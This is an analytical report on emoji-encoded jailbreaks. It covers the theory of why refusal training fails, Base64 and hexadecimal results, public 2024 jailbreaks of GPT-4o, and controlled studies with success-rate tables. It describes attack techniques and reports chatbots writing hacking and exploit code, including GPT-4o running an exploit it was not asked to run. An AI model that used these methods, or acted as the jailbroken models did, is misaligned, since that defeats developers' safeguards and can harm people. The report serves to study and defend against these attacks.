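# Emoji-encoded jailbreaks: harmful requests written in emoji

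## What an emoji-encoded request is and why safety training may miss it

An emoji-encoded request is a message to a chatbot in which visible emoji replace some or all of the words. A harmless example is "How do I reheat 🍕 without drying out the crust?" The large language models behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, usually handle such questions without trouble. Emoji-encoded requests became a safety concern in 2024, when people who test chatbots for weaknesses publicly showed that replacing some words with emoji could get answers to some requests that a chatbot refused in plain words.

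A model learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and the model learns languages, facts and some familiarity with codes and odd notations. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. The part that teaches it to decline, called refusal training, may consist of example requests that break the developer's rules, each paired with the response the model should give. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its refusal training should have prevented.

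The slice of pizza in the question about reheating is a substitution emoji, because it stands in for a word. A decorative emoji, like the party popper in "Help me plan a picnic 🎉", changes the tone of a request without replacing a word. This report does not cover the technique described in Butler's *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji* (2025), which attaches invisible text to an emoji.

### How a model receives an emoji

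A computer represents the picture 🍕 as a number from Unicode, the international standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems. The number is 1F355 in base 16, a notation programmers use, and the reference entry *U+1F355 Slice of Pizza* dates the character to 2010. To store or send the character, software converts its number into bytes. UTF-8, the common scheme for this, uses one byte for an ordinary English letter and up to four for other characters. The pizza slice takes four: F0 9F 8D 95.

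Most language models work on tokens, which are units of text, often pieces of words, because sequences of bytes would be too long. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, explain byte-pair encoding, the usual way of choosing tokens. The procedure starts with the 256 possible bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbors in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. In their toy example, three merges shorten the string "aaabdaaabac" from eleven symbols to five. Real vocabularies have 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

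Frequent strings therefore get a single token, while rare ones stay split into several. The tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, has a single token for "modernization" with the space before it but splits the rarer high-numbered Unicode characters across several tokens, according to *gptf 8 a tokenizer based character encoding* (2025). Most emoji are split too. For example, the rocket emoji becomes three tokens in the tokenizer of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to *chatgpt tokens and unicode* (2025).

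A tokenizer that builds its tokens from bytes cannot give 🍕 and the word "pizza" a token in common, because their UTF-8 encodings share no bytes. The word is 70 69 7A 7A 61 and the emoji is F0 9F 8D 95. *When 😊 Turns Hostile* (Cui, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, which splits the word "microbe" into "micro" and "be" but the microbe emoji into three unreadable fragments. The model converts each token into a list of learned numbers, and the rest of the network works on those numbers. Nothing in the input itself connects the emoji with the word, so the model has to learn the connection from text in which both appear in similar contexts. Pre-training supplies a great deal of such text.

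Refusals can carry over from one set of tokens to another. When Williams-King and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese about breaking into a car, the model refused in Japanese, even though Japanese characters share no bytes with English letters. The strangeness of emoji tokens is therefore not enough to explain why emoji get past refusal training, and a full explanation also has to cover why refusals sometimes fail to carry over.

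### Two ways refusal training can fail

The most influential explanation predates the emoji demonstrations. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in how developers train models, and they used these two ideas to explain existing attacks and design new ones.

They call the first "competing objectives". A developer trains one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. In one attack, they told the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal is very unlikely to come after such an opening. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave harmful answers to 22% of the test requests with the enthusiastic opening and to 6% when the opening was only "Hello!".

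The second weakness is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model learns to work with some kinds of text in which it was never taught to refuse. If a harmful request arrives in such a form, the model can understand and follow it without its refusal training taking effect. This explanation seems to fit emoji especially well. Competing objectives may also matter, because decorative emoji can make a request look like a game, and people often surround an encoded request with instructions about how to reply.

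### The Base64 test

Wei and colleagues' clearest example of mismatched generalization was Base64, a standard way of encoding any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 text looks like gibberish to a person, but it is common on the web, and large models learned to read it in pre-training. Refusal training probably contained few or no requests written in Base64.

The researchers tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in late April and early May 2023. The main set had 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's collection of adversarial conversations. The developers therefore already knew about these requests. The researchers read every response and labeled it as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic of the original request, or unclear. They used a second set of 317 requests, generated by GPT-4, only for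 the three strongest attacks. Base64 on its own was not one of those attacks, so its results come only from the 32 requests in the main set.

| Form of the request | GPT-4, harmful answers | Claude v1.3, harmful answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 request, Base64 answer | 34% | 38% | 3% | 91% |
| Base64 request, ordinary answer | 9% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
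| Base64 request, no instructions | 16% | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Plain request, Base64 answer | 6% | 3% | 0% | 91% |

The 34% and 38% figures support the theory best, but they come from an attack that also asked for the answer in Base64. A refusal in Base64 does not begin with the familiar words of a refusal, and Wei and colleagues compare this effect to that of the enthusiastic opening. When they encoded only the request, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to three of 32 requests, compared with one in plain text, and Claude v1.3 gave none. They judge encoding the request to be more important than encoding the answer, but encoding only the answer still produced two harmful answers from GPT-4 and one from Claude v1.3. An emoji-encoded request normally leaves the answer in ordinary language, so the results for encoding only the request are the closer comparison.

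GPT-3.5 Turbo illustrates the other half of the theory, that an encoded request fails when the model can't read the encoding. It failed even a harmless riddle in every Base64 version of the test, and most of its responses to the harmful requests were neither refusals nor answers. Its inability to read Base64 protected it in a sense, but it was still vulnerable to attacks it could follow. A popular role-play prompt drew harmful answers to 97% of the requests.

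Wei and colleagues did not test emoji as an encoding. Emoji appear in their study only as labels for the replies of an imaginary unrestricted character, in a few role-play prompts copied from a jailbreak-sharing site. Developers have since replaced all three models in the study, so its percentages don't show how a current chatbot would respond to Base64, let alone emoji.

Williams-King and colleagues later asked OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini one of the 2023 questions, about cutting down a stop sign. The model refused the plain question. It did not refuse the Base64 version, but its decoded reply was mostly nonsense. This single example mainly shows that a model can fail to refuse without giving a useful answer.

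### Why larger models do not solve it by themselves

In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues argue that more data and computing power alone won't make a model better at refusing harmful requests. They give a different reason for each of the two ways they think safety training fails.

Competing objectives come from what the training rewards. OpenAI's InstructGPT method, which GPT-4 reportedly builds on, scores a model on the quality of its responses but also penalizes it for drifting from its pre-trained state and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. The procedure therefore involves a trade-off between safety and the older aims, whatever the model's size. Scale may even worsen mismatched generalization, because each new ability allows harmful requests to arrive in another form, and refusal training is not guaranteed to extend as far as the abilities do. For example, GPT-4 could follow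 a request in Base64, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, but it had fewer safeguards there than in plain English.

They conclude that safety mechanisms must be as capable as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 will pass a Base64 request that the model can decode. *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (2026) raises a similar concern about keyword filters, since emoji do not match a list of forbidden words.

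The argument is sound, but it concerns only scaling, and a developer might still be able to extend refusal training to the new forms. The evidence that scale opened a gap also comes from comparing two models that differ in much besides size. On the role-play prompt, the larger model gave harmful answers less often than the smaller one, though it still did so for 75% of the requests. Patching one form of attack was not enough in 2023 either. Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers to the role-play prompt, but at least one of the other attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

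### Emoji beside other encodings

*From LLMs to MLLMs*, a survey of jailbreaks by Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), classes Morse code and low-resource languages, those with little text online, with Base64 as examples of mismatched generalization. Cui and colleagues add ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters, and suggest that the same deficiency in safety training may explain why emoji work. They regard emoji as a mixture of ordinary language and something like a code, because people use them in everyday writing but have to combine them and rely on context to express something harmful.

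Emoji are easier to use than most of these. Base64 and ciphers follow an exact rule that both sides must know. ASCII art takes some effort to draw, and a user must learn a low-resource language or translate the request into it. Emoji need no key, and anyone with a phone can type them.

Decoding Base64 recovers the original request exactly, but a model has to guess what an emoji means. Cui and colleagues use the emoji of a banknote with wings to mean "well-paid" in a request for job suggestions and "scam" in a question about doing something to people online. If the model guesses wrong, it answers a different question. Wei and colleagues saw this happen with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, when a request about unlicensed guns produced a list of websites for fonts. Translation can cause the same problem. When Williams-King and colleagues added a demand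 for a reply in English to their Japanese question, GPT-4o answered, but the Japanese wording meant breaking a car rather than breaking into one, and the answer was about damaging cars.

Wei and colleagues' explanation of the Base64 result can't be assumed to apply to emoji. They attribute the result to the unnaturalness of the input, which made it unlikely that refusal training contained anything similar. But emoji are common in everyday messages, so a collection of realistic harmful requests may well include some. An emoji-encoded request also usually keeps several ordinary words that a model has learned to treat as warning signs. Refusal training probably lacks only a narrower set of requests, in which emoji replace the specific words that would have revealed the harmful intent.

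### What the theory predicts

If mismatched generalization explains emoji jailbreaks, a capable model should refuse a harmful request in ordinary words (the plain-text control) but answer the same request written with substitution emoji. Its answer should address the original question, and it should correctly explain what the emoji version means when asked. A model too weak to read the emoji should give nothing useful, like GPT-3.5 Turbo when given Base64. Success should therefore be highest where a model's understanding of emoji most exceeds what its refusal training covers, and should fall if the developer adds such requests to that training.

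The clearest evidence against the theory would be a model that interprets the emoji correctly, has had no refusal training on anything like them, and still refuses the emoji version as reliably as the plain one, since this would show that its refusals had generalized. Outsiders can seldom run this test on a commercial chatbot because they do not know what its refusal training contained. If the chatbot refuses, a defender of the theory can always suppose that the training included emoji. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly with proprietary models.

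Writing a request in emoji often means rephrasing the rest of the sentence, and the new phrasing may be vaguer or milder than the original. If a researcher turns each emoji back into its word, changes nothing else, and the model still answers, then the jailbreak worked because of the phrasing rather than the emoji. If a model gives useful harmful answers but cannot say what the emoji mean, that also suggests the surrounding words are responsible. If the jailbreak stops working when the researcher removes an instruction about how to reply, competing objectives is the better explanation.

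## Demonstrations on public chatbots in 2024

In *ChatGPT-4o Guardrail Jailbreak*, published on October 28, the security researcher Marco Figueroa (2024) reported that GPT-4o had written a hacking tool in reply to a request made partly of emoji. Figueroa manages Mozilla's programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws in AI models, and he published the report on the website of one of them, 0DIN. Mozilla had started 0DIN that June and offered up to $15,000 for critical findings, according to the SecurityWeek article *ChatGPT Jailbreak*.

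### Figueroa's emoji request

Figueroa asked for an SQL injection tool written in the programming language Python. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL commands where a website asks for ordinary text, such as a name, and the site's database runs them.

Figueroa's request was one short line. He used emoji for the verb and for Python, an abbreviation in ordinary letters for the name of the attack, an arrow to join the parts, and another emoji to hint at mischief. He writes that ChatGPT interpreted the line correctly and gave him what he asked for, with a disclaimer about ethical hacking at the end.

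The emoji in this line hid very little. The verb and the name of the programming language are common in harmless requests, and the mischievous emoji, if anything, made the purpose look worse. The only sensitive term was the name of the attack, which Figueroa disguised with an abbreviation that most programmers could read. He argues that symbols and abbreviations make it harder for word filters to detect what a user wants. That would explain the abbreviation, but it doesn't explain the emoji well. They may still have helped by making the line look playful, which would be an effect of tone rather than encoding.

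Figueroa also says that ChatGPT associated the mischievous emoji with security testing, but he offers no evidence for this, such as the model's own paraphrase of the request. The disclaimer does suggest that the model recognized the subject as hacking, so simple incomprehension probably does not explain why it answered.

### The hexadecimal request in the same post

Figueroa discusses the emoji request in a few paragraphs near the end of his post. His main finding concerns hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that can represent any text as pairs of symbols. He converted a request for attack code into hexadecimal and placed it in a numbered list of tasks that began with decoding it.

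The code was meant to exploit CVE-2024-41110, a known flaw in Docker, a tool for packaging and running software. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the add-ons that check whether a command is allowed. GPT-4o took about a minute to write a program and then tried to run it, which Figueroa had not asked it to do. He calls the program functional and almost identical to one that another researcher had put on the code-sharing site GitHub. But the GitHub address he gives contains the number of a different flaw, CVE-2024-4323, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the program would have worked against Docker.

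The hexadecimal case is still the stronger of the two because it can be compared with a plain-text request. SecurityWeek reported that ChatGPT refuses a plain request to exploit a numbered flaw, telling the user that the request violates its usage policies. Neither SecurityWeek nor Figueroa reports a plain-text control for the emoji request. But the hexadecimal prompt changed more than the encoding. It also split the work into steps, and Nelson reports in *Mozilla*, an article for the security news site Dark Reading, that Figueroa had replaced letters with digits in the hidden word "exploit".

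Figueroa attributes the hexadecimal result to GPT-4o handling each step separately without evaluating where the steps lead. This can't explain the emoji result, since the emoji request had only one step. His advice to decode hexadecimal and Base64 before checking a request would not help much with emoji, because no fixed rule turns emoji back into words.

Citing experience, he gave Nelson a simpler explanation, that the protection is "just word filters". That doesn't easily explain the refusal that Williams-King and colleagues got from GPT-4o in Japanese, unless the filter also listed Japanese words. Outsiders can't easily tell a filter around the model from refusal training inside it, and a disguised request could get past either.

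### Pliny the Liberator's demonstrations

Figueroa credits Pliny the Liberator with popularizing the emoji technique on the social network X. Pliny is a pseudonymous jailbreaker whom reporters in 2024 also knew as Pliny the Prompter. *Jailbreaking AGI*, a 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, introduces Pliny as a leader of BT6, a group of 28 hackers who look for weaknesses in AI systems. The attribution rests on Figueroa, who gives no date or example. Pliny's best-documented jailbreaks of GPT-4o used other methods.

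The first demonstration came on May 13, 2024, the day OpenAI released the model. According to VentureBeat (2024), the launch began at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time, and Pliny posted a working prompt at 2:29 p.m. The prompt specified a layout for the reply and asked for the answer in leetspeak, an internet spelling that replaces some letters with digits. VentureBeat's examples of what it unlocked are fairly mild: explicit song lyrics and attempts to diagnose a patient from an uploaded X-ray.

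The instructions in that prompt were in ordinary English and the leetspeak was in the answer, so the closest comparison in Wei and colleagues' study is the plain request that asked for a Base64 answer. The prescribed layout also suggests competing objectives at least as much as mismatched generalization.

On May 29 Pliny released "Godmode GPT", a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT with one user's stored instructions that other people can open). Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) describes screenshots in which a user asks in garbled leetspeak how to make an illegal drug, and the chatbot explains in the same style. The article suggests that leetspeak got the request past the safeguards, but allows that Pliny might simply enjoy leetspeak and have used another trick. Emoji appear only in Pliny's announcement on X, as decoration for human readers.

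Pliny also published a prompt against the smaller GPT-4o mini in July. The programmer Simon Willison recorded it as an example of prompt injection, an input that makes a model abandon its operator's instructions. The operator had told the model to translate English into French, but Pliny's text told it to write a haiku in English. OpenAI had trained this model with a new technique to make it follow such instructions, and Willison concluded that the technique did not yet fully work. The prompt contained no emoji, and the example has little bearing on refusals because a haiku is harmless.

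Success with leetspeak is only weak evidence that emoji encoding works, because a leetspeak digit usually looks like the letter it replaces, so a reader can restore the word letter by letter.

Pliny may well have used emoji too. Pliny told VentureBeat that they first check whether a new model will role-play, how it writes poems, and whether it can convert between languages or encode and decode text. Someone using the idea of mismatched generalization to look for jailbreaks would search in much the same way.

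### How companies and the press responded

OpenAI removed Godmode within hours. According to BGR, a technology news site, the company told another outlet, Futurism, that it was aware of the custom GPT and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies". Deleting a custom GPT removes its stored instructions from the ChatGPT website but does not change the model that followed them. BGR's writer expected OpenAI to block similar instructions too, though the quoted statement mentions no such fix. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI did not answer when Futurism asked whether the leetspeak had got around the safeguards.

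According to the introduction of VentureBeat's article, OpenAI patched the May 13 prompt. But in the interview that follows, Pliny says that, to their knowledge, OpenAI and other developers had never "fully patched" any of Pliny's jailbreaks. Pliny says that when people reported that a prompt had stopped working, "a few retries or a couple of word changes" were enough to make it work again.

Both accounts could be true, because a developer may block one wording without fixing the underlying weakness. But Pliny's standard for calling a jailbreak unpatched was generous, since a prompt that needs several retries doesn't work every time, and one that needs new words is strictly a different prompt. Pliny also said they wanted people to see guardrails as "relatively fruitless endeavors". Later evidence only partly supports that view. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher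 at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that testers could still jailbreak every leading model, but that for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours.

SecurityWeek tried both of Figueroa's methods on GPT-4o within days of his post. Neither worked, so SecurityWeek inferred that OpenAI had patched the vulnerabilities, but its article includes no confirmation from OpenAI. Nelson was still waiting for OpenAI's comment when he published his own article.

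SecurityWeek also made the emoji result sound worse than Figueroa had. Its article calls the tool malicious and leaves out the disclaimer Figueroa mentioned. Figueroa described the tool as "related to SQL injection testing".

Figueroa wrote that other popular models blocked the emoji request, but he did not name them. He separately told Nelson that Anthropic had "the strongest security" because it checks both what users send and what the model returns, which he said made jailbreaking ten times harder. That praise was for how Anthropic's models resisted his tactics in general, and Nelson's article never mentions emoji, so the two remarks do not establish that Anthropic's filters stopped the emoji request.

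Pliny's experience with Anthropic differed from Figueroa's. When VentureBeat asked which models were easiest to jailbreak, Pliny listed Anthropic's Haiku alongside GPT-4o and Google's gemini-pro, and named a jailbreak of Claude Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, as a favorite. The interview took place months before Figueroa's report, so Anthropic may have strengthened its defenses in between. The two may also have used different products or had different luck. They agree on one point, as Pliny found models hardest to jailbreak when a strict filter wiped the whole conversation, and gave Microsoft's Copilot and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as examples.

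### What a single demonstration can establish

BGR reports that Futurism's staff tried Godmode before OpenAI took it down and that it helped them with making a drug and hotwiring a car. This is good evidence against the claim that a model always refuses, because one success is enough to refute that claim and people other than Godmode's maker got the result.

Figueroa's emoji request establishes less, because it isn't clear that OpenAI meant GPT-4o to refuse it. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their own websites, and these testers use SQL injection tools. GPT-4o might have written the same program, with the same disclaimer, for someone who asked in plain words. Other models' refusals are some evidence that the request was unacceptable, but developers differ in what they allow. The demonstration does show that GPT-4o could read a mixture of emoji and shorthand well enough to act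 on it. The theory requires that ability, but the ability alone doesn't show a failure to refuse.

These reports also don't give a success rate. Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, so they can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in the next. People who published jailbreaks had little reason to publish their failed attempts. If someone tries 20 different prompts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A screenshot of that success will look the same as one from a prompt that works every time.

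Randomness makes a failed reproduction just as hard to interpret. Fortune (2023) reported that a jailbreak prompt may work only occasionally and that companies keep updating their models. If a prompt works 30% of the time and a reporter tries it three times, all three attempts will fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The chance that every attempt fails drops below 5% only after nine attempts. SecurityWeek does not say how many times it tried the prompt. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, as SecurityWeek inferred, a routine update may have changed the model's behavior by accident, or the reporter may have been unlucky.

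A small experiment could have shown what the emoji contributed to Figueroa's result. A researcher would write four versions of his line: one in plain words, one in plain words with the attack abbreviated, one with the emoji but the attack's full name, and the original. The researcher would then send each version to the same model many times in the same week and count how often it answered. If GPT-4o answered the plain version as often as the original, there was no jailbreak. If it refused the plain version but answered both abbreviated versions equally often, the abbreviation was responsible. The results would show that the emoji made a difference only if the model answered the emoji versions more often than the matching versions in words.

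## Controlled tests of emoji prompts

In *When Smiley Turns Hostile*, Cui and colleagues ran the comparison that the 2024 demonstrations lacked. They released the study in September 2025, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published it in March 2026.

The researchers started with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that another team published in 2023. A language model rewrote each request, replacing sensitive words with emoji and adding decorative emoji to make it look playful. People then read the rewrites and corrected any whose meaning had changed. The researchers tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They repeated every experiment three times.

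GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The main result for each model is its harmfulness ratio, the percentage of answers that scored 5.

The models tended to explain the emoji at length instead of answering, so the researchers added an instruction to answer directly and briefly. The study's main tables do not compare results with and without this instruction, so it may have caused some of the success through competing objectives.

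### How much the emoji added

Cui and colleagues tested the original requests, the emoji versions, and two controls. In one control they turned the emoji back into words, and in the other they deleted the emoji and left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

| Model | Original wording | Emoji turned back into words | Emoji deleted | With emoji | Share of the rise due to emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
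| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 14.00% | 13.00% | 65.76% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 16.32% | 15.48% | 47.50% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.69% | 55.19% | 21.90% | 65.19% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.00% | 42.76% | 24.62% | 64.04% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00% | 2.34% | 7.12% | 28.46% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00% | 16.33% | 16.13% | 40.19% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.00% | 30.25% | 32.51% | 39.81% | 24% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the gap between the emoji version and the version in words as a share of the emoji version's total rise over the original wording. For GPT-4o, this share is (65.76 − 14.00) / (65.76 − 0.00), or about 79%. Rewording alone got some harmful answers out of GPT-4o, but the emoji accounted for most of the rise, as mismatched generalization predicts.

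Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, gave extremely harmful answers to 55.19% of the rewritten requests even with every emoji turned back into a word. Its rate was 57.5 points higher for the emoji versions than for the original requests, but the emoji added only 10 of those points, so comparing just those two versions would overstate the effect of the emoji. Averaged over the seven models, the share of extremely harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 25.3% with the rewording and to 50.1% with the emoji, so each contributed about half of the increase.

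It isn't clear why rewording mattered so much. AdvBench had been public for two years, and developers may have trained their models on its exact sentences, which would make the models unusually likely to refuse the original wording. The rewrites may also ask for the same thing more mildly. In either case, refusal training failed to carry over to new phrasing in ordinary English, so emoji aren't needed to explain the failure.

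The version in words is an imperfect control. In the example that Cui and colleagues print, the decorative emoji also became words, which made the sentence awkward, and a word can be blunter than the emoji it replaces. Neither of the control figures for GPT-4o, 14.00% and 13.00%, corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 520, or out of the 1,560 that three runs would produce, so they may come from a smaller sample. A small sample probably wouldn't account for a gap of more than 50 points, but it might make the exact share of 79% unreliable.

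### Doubts about the grading

Qwen2.5 72B still scored 32.51% after the emoji were deleted, although this left gaps where the sensitive words had been and should have ruined the requests. It scored 39.81% with the emoji in place and 30.25% with the words restored. The model may have guessed the subject from the remaining words and written something dangerous. GPT-4o may also have given 5s to unpleasant text that did not answer the original request.

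The average scores on the 1-to-5 scale point toward the second explanation. For six of the seven models, the average was higher with the emoji deleted than with the words restored. GPT-4 averaged 2.73 on the incomplete sentences and 1.77 on the complete ones, although its harmfulness ratios for the two were almost equal. A refusal normally scores 1, so a model that tries to answer an incomplete sentence can average higher than one that interprets the request correctly and refuses. Counting only scores of 5 removes much of this problem, though apparently not all of it for Qwen2.5 72B.

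The grading method can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 AdvBench requests into low-resource languages and tested three models. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the responses were specific and convincing answers. Of the 50 final responses from Vicuna, one of the models, 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

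They did not test emoji, but the same mistake is easy to make with emoji, since a model that explains what the emoji mean has neither refused nor helped. Cui and colleagues' direct-answer instruction and five-point scale both guard against it. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares six authors with the emoji study, also provides some support for using GPT-4o as a grader. Its GPT-4o judgments agreed with human ones more than 95% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. But that was a different experiment with a different grading procedure, so a human check of the 5s that Qwen2.5 72B received for incomplete sentences would be more informative.

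### Substitution and decorative emoji

Cui and colleagues tested the two uses of emoji separately by removing one kind of emoji at a time from 50 of the most toxic requests. Turning the substitution emoji back into words lowered the harmfulness ratio for every model, by 18 points on average. Removing the decorative emoji lowered it by about 4 points on average and did not change it for Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5 72B.

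Llama 3 8B showed the clearest difference between substitution and decorative emoji. It gave extremely harmful answers to 28% of the requests with or without the decorative emoji, and to none when the sensitive words were restored in place of the substitution emoji. GPT-4o's rate fell from 64% to 40% without the substitution emoji and to 58% without the decorative ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model for which the two kinds mattered equally, with removal of either lowering its rate by 14 points.

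Cui and colleagues argue that emoji decoration still helps a jailbreak when the sensitive words are visible. GPT-4o scored 40% on requests with their words restored and their decoration kept, but only 14% on the version with no emoji. However, the first figure comes from 50 requests and the second from the full set. Qwen2.5 72B scored lower with decoration (10%) than without any emoji (30.25%), and Llama 3 8B also scored slightly lower with decoration. If the effect on GPT-4o is real, it looks more like a response to a change of tone than a failure to recognize a code.

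### Earlier jailbreaks and other languages

Cui and colleagues say that emoji outperform three earlier jailbreak methods. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise a prompt repeatedly, and DeepInception places the request inside nested fiction. On the shared set of 50 requests, emoji beat all three methods for GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama 3 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR reached 54% and emoji 46%. For GPT-4, TAP beat emoji by one request (46% to 44%), and for Qwen2.5 72B, emoji tied with PAIR.

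A related experiment gives stronger evidence that the emoji themselves have an effect. The researchers kept the structure of prompts produced by the three older methods and changed only the sensitive words and the decoration. The harmfulness ratio rose in all 21 combinations of model and method, by 2 to 30 points. The smallest gain is one extra answer out of 50, but increases in all 21 combinations would be very unlikely if emoji had no effect. Because the rest of each prompt stayed much the same, rewording is a weaker explanation for these gains than for Gemini 1.5 Pro's result in the main test.

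For the test in other languages, Google Translate translated the words in the 50 emoji prompts into Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian. The prompts still worked after translation, with ratios from 16% for Qwen2.5 7B in Spanish to 76% for GPT-4o in French, though every model's ratio was lower in Russian than in English. The published results don't show how much the emoji contributed because they include no plain-text controls in these languages.

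### What the models do with the emoji

Cui and colleagues tested whether models understand emoji-encoded requests by replacing the sensitive words in 100 requests with emoji and asking four models whether the emoji conveyed harmful intent. GPT-4o answered yes for 87% of the requests, Gemini 2.0 Flash for 81%, Qwen2.5 7B for 65% and Llama 3 8B for 41%.

The four models rank in the same order by harmfulness ratio as by how well they read emoji, as mismatched generalization predicts. That order disappears when the effect of the rewording is removed. The emoji added 52 points for GPT-4o but only 21 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, less than the 26 they added for Llama 3 8B. Four models are too few to settle whether reading emoji better makes a model more vulnerable. The test also contained only harmful requests, so a model that treated all emoji as suspicious would have scored well. A model that recognizes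 harm when asked about it may still miss it when answering a request.

The next probe measured refusals directly. The researchers took 100 pairs of requests, identical except that emoji replaced the sensitive words in one of each pair, and calculated:

PACT(x, y) = LP(x → {e}, y) − LP(x, y)

Here x is the plain request, x → {e} is the same request with emoji, and y is the first token of the model's refusal. LP is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that token. A negative PACT means that the emoji made the model less likely to begin a refusal. For example, if the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.3, PACT would be ln 0.3 − ln 0.9, or about −1.1.

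The values were consistently negative for Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o. All three models refused every plain request but failed to refuse some of the emoji versions. The surrounding sentence did not change, so this is good evidence that emoji weaken refusals on their own. It is weaker evidence of harm, because a model can decline in different words, which also lowers the probability of the usual opening, and a response that isn't a refusal may be useless. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3 8B began as if complying but provided no real content. In another, GPT-4o produced false information about a disease outbreak.

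Cui and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations just before the first output token. On a two-dimensional plot of these activations, the plain requests and the emoji versions formed separate groups. The researchers suggest that the emoji push a request outside the region where the model has learned to refuse. That may be right, but harmless requests with and without emoji might separate just as clearly, and the plot doesn't show that the separation causes the models not to refuse.

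They trace the separation to the tokenizers. The GPT-4o and Llama 3 tokenizers split more than 97% of 1,393 single-character emoji into several tokens. But unusual tokens can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o refused a harmful question in Japanese.

Last, they examined the kind of text that models learn from. They searched about 100,000 pages of C4, a public collection of web text, for the 61 emoji that appeared most often in their prompts, and found 398 pages that contained at least one. GPT-4o judged whether each page was toxic. About a third of the emoji appeared in toxic contexts, such as gambling, fraud and illegal downloads. The sample was small, with an average of six or seven pages per emoji, and they didn't compare the emoji with the equivalent words. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows how closely C4 resembles the training data of GPT-4o or Gemini. It's also unclear whether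 these associations would help or hinder a jailbreak, since a model that associates an emoji with fraud might be quicker to recognize a fraudulent request.

Yang and colleagues provide a better test of whether refusals can extend to emoji prompts. Before any extra training, their model gave harmful answers to 29% of prompts whose emoji were close in meaning to the words they replaced, and to 33% of emoji prompts whose meaning was harder to work out. They then trained the model on safety data in English, Chinese and Korean, using five methods. The first figure fell to between 3% and 10%, and the second to between 4% and 21%.

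Refusals can therefore carry over to emoji to a considerable extent without emoji-specific training, more than one would expect from a simple version of mismatched generalization. But with every method, more prompts succeeded when the model had to infer the meaning. There seems to be a gap between what a model can work out and what it will refuse, though a narrower one than the idea of a separate emoji code suggests.

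### Tests on small open models

Gopinadh and Hussain (2026) found much lower rates in *Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 prompts and ran them on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sorted the responses with keyword lists and then checked them by hand. They called a response partial if it was ambiguous, which often meant the model had read the prompt in a harmless sense.

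| Model | Successful | Partial | Failed | Reported "ethical compliance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 15 | 30 | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 15 | 30 | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 18 | 29 | 88% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100% |

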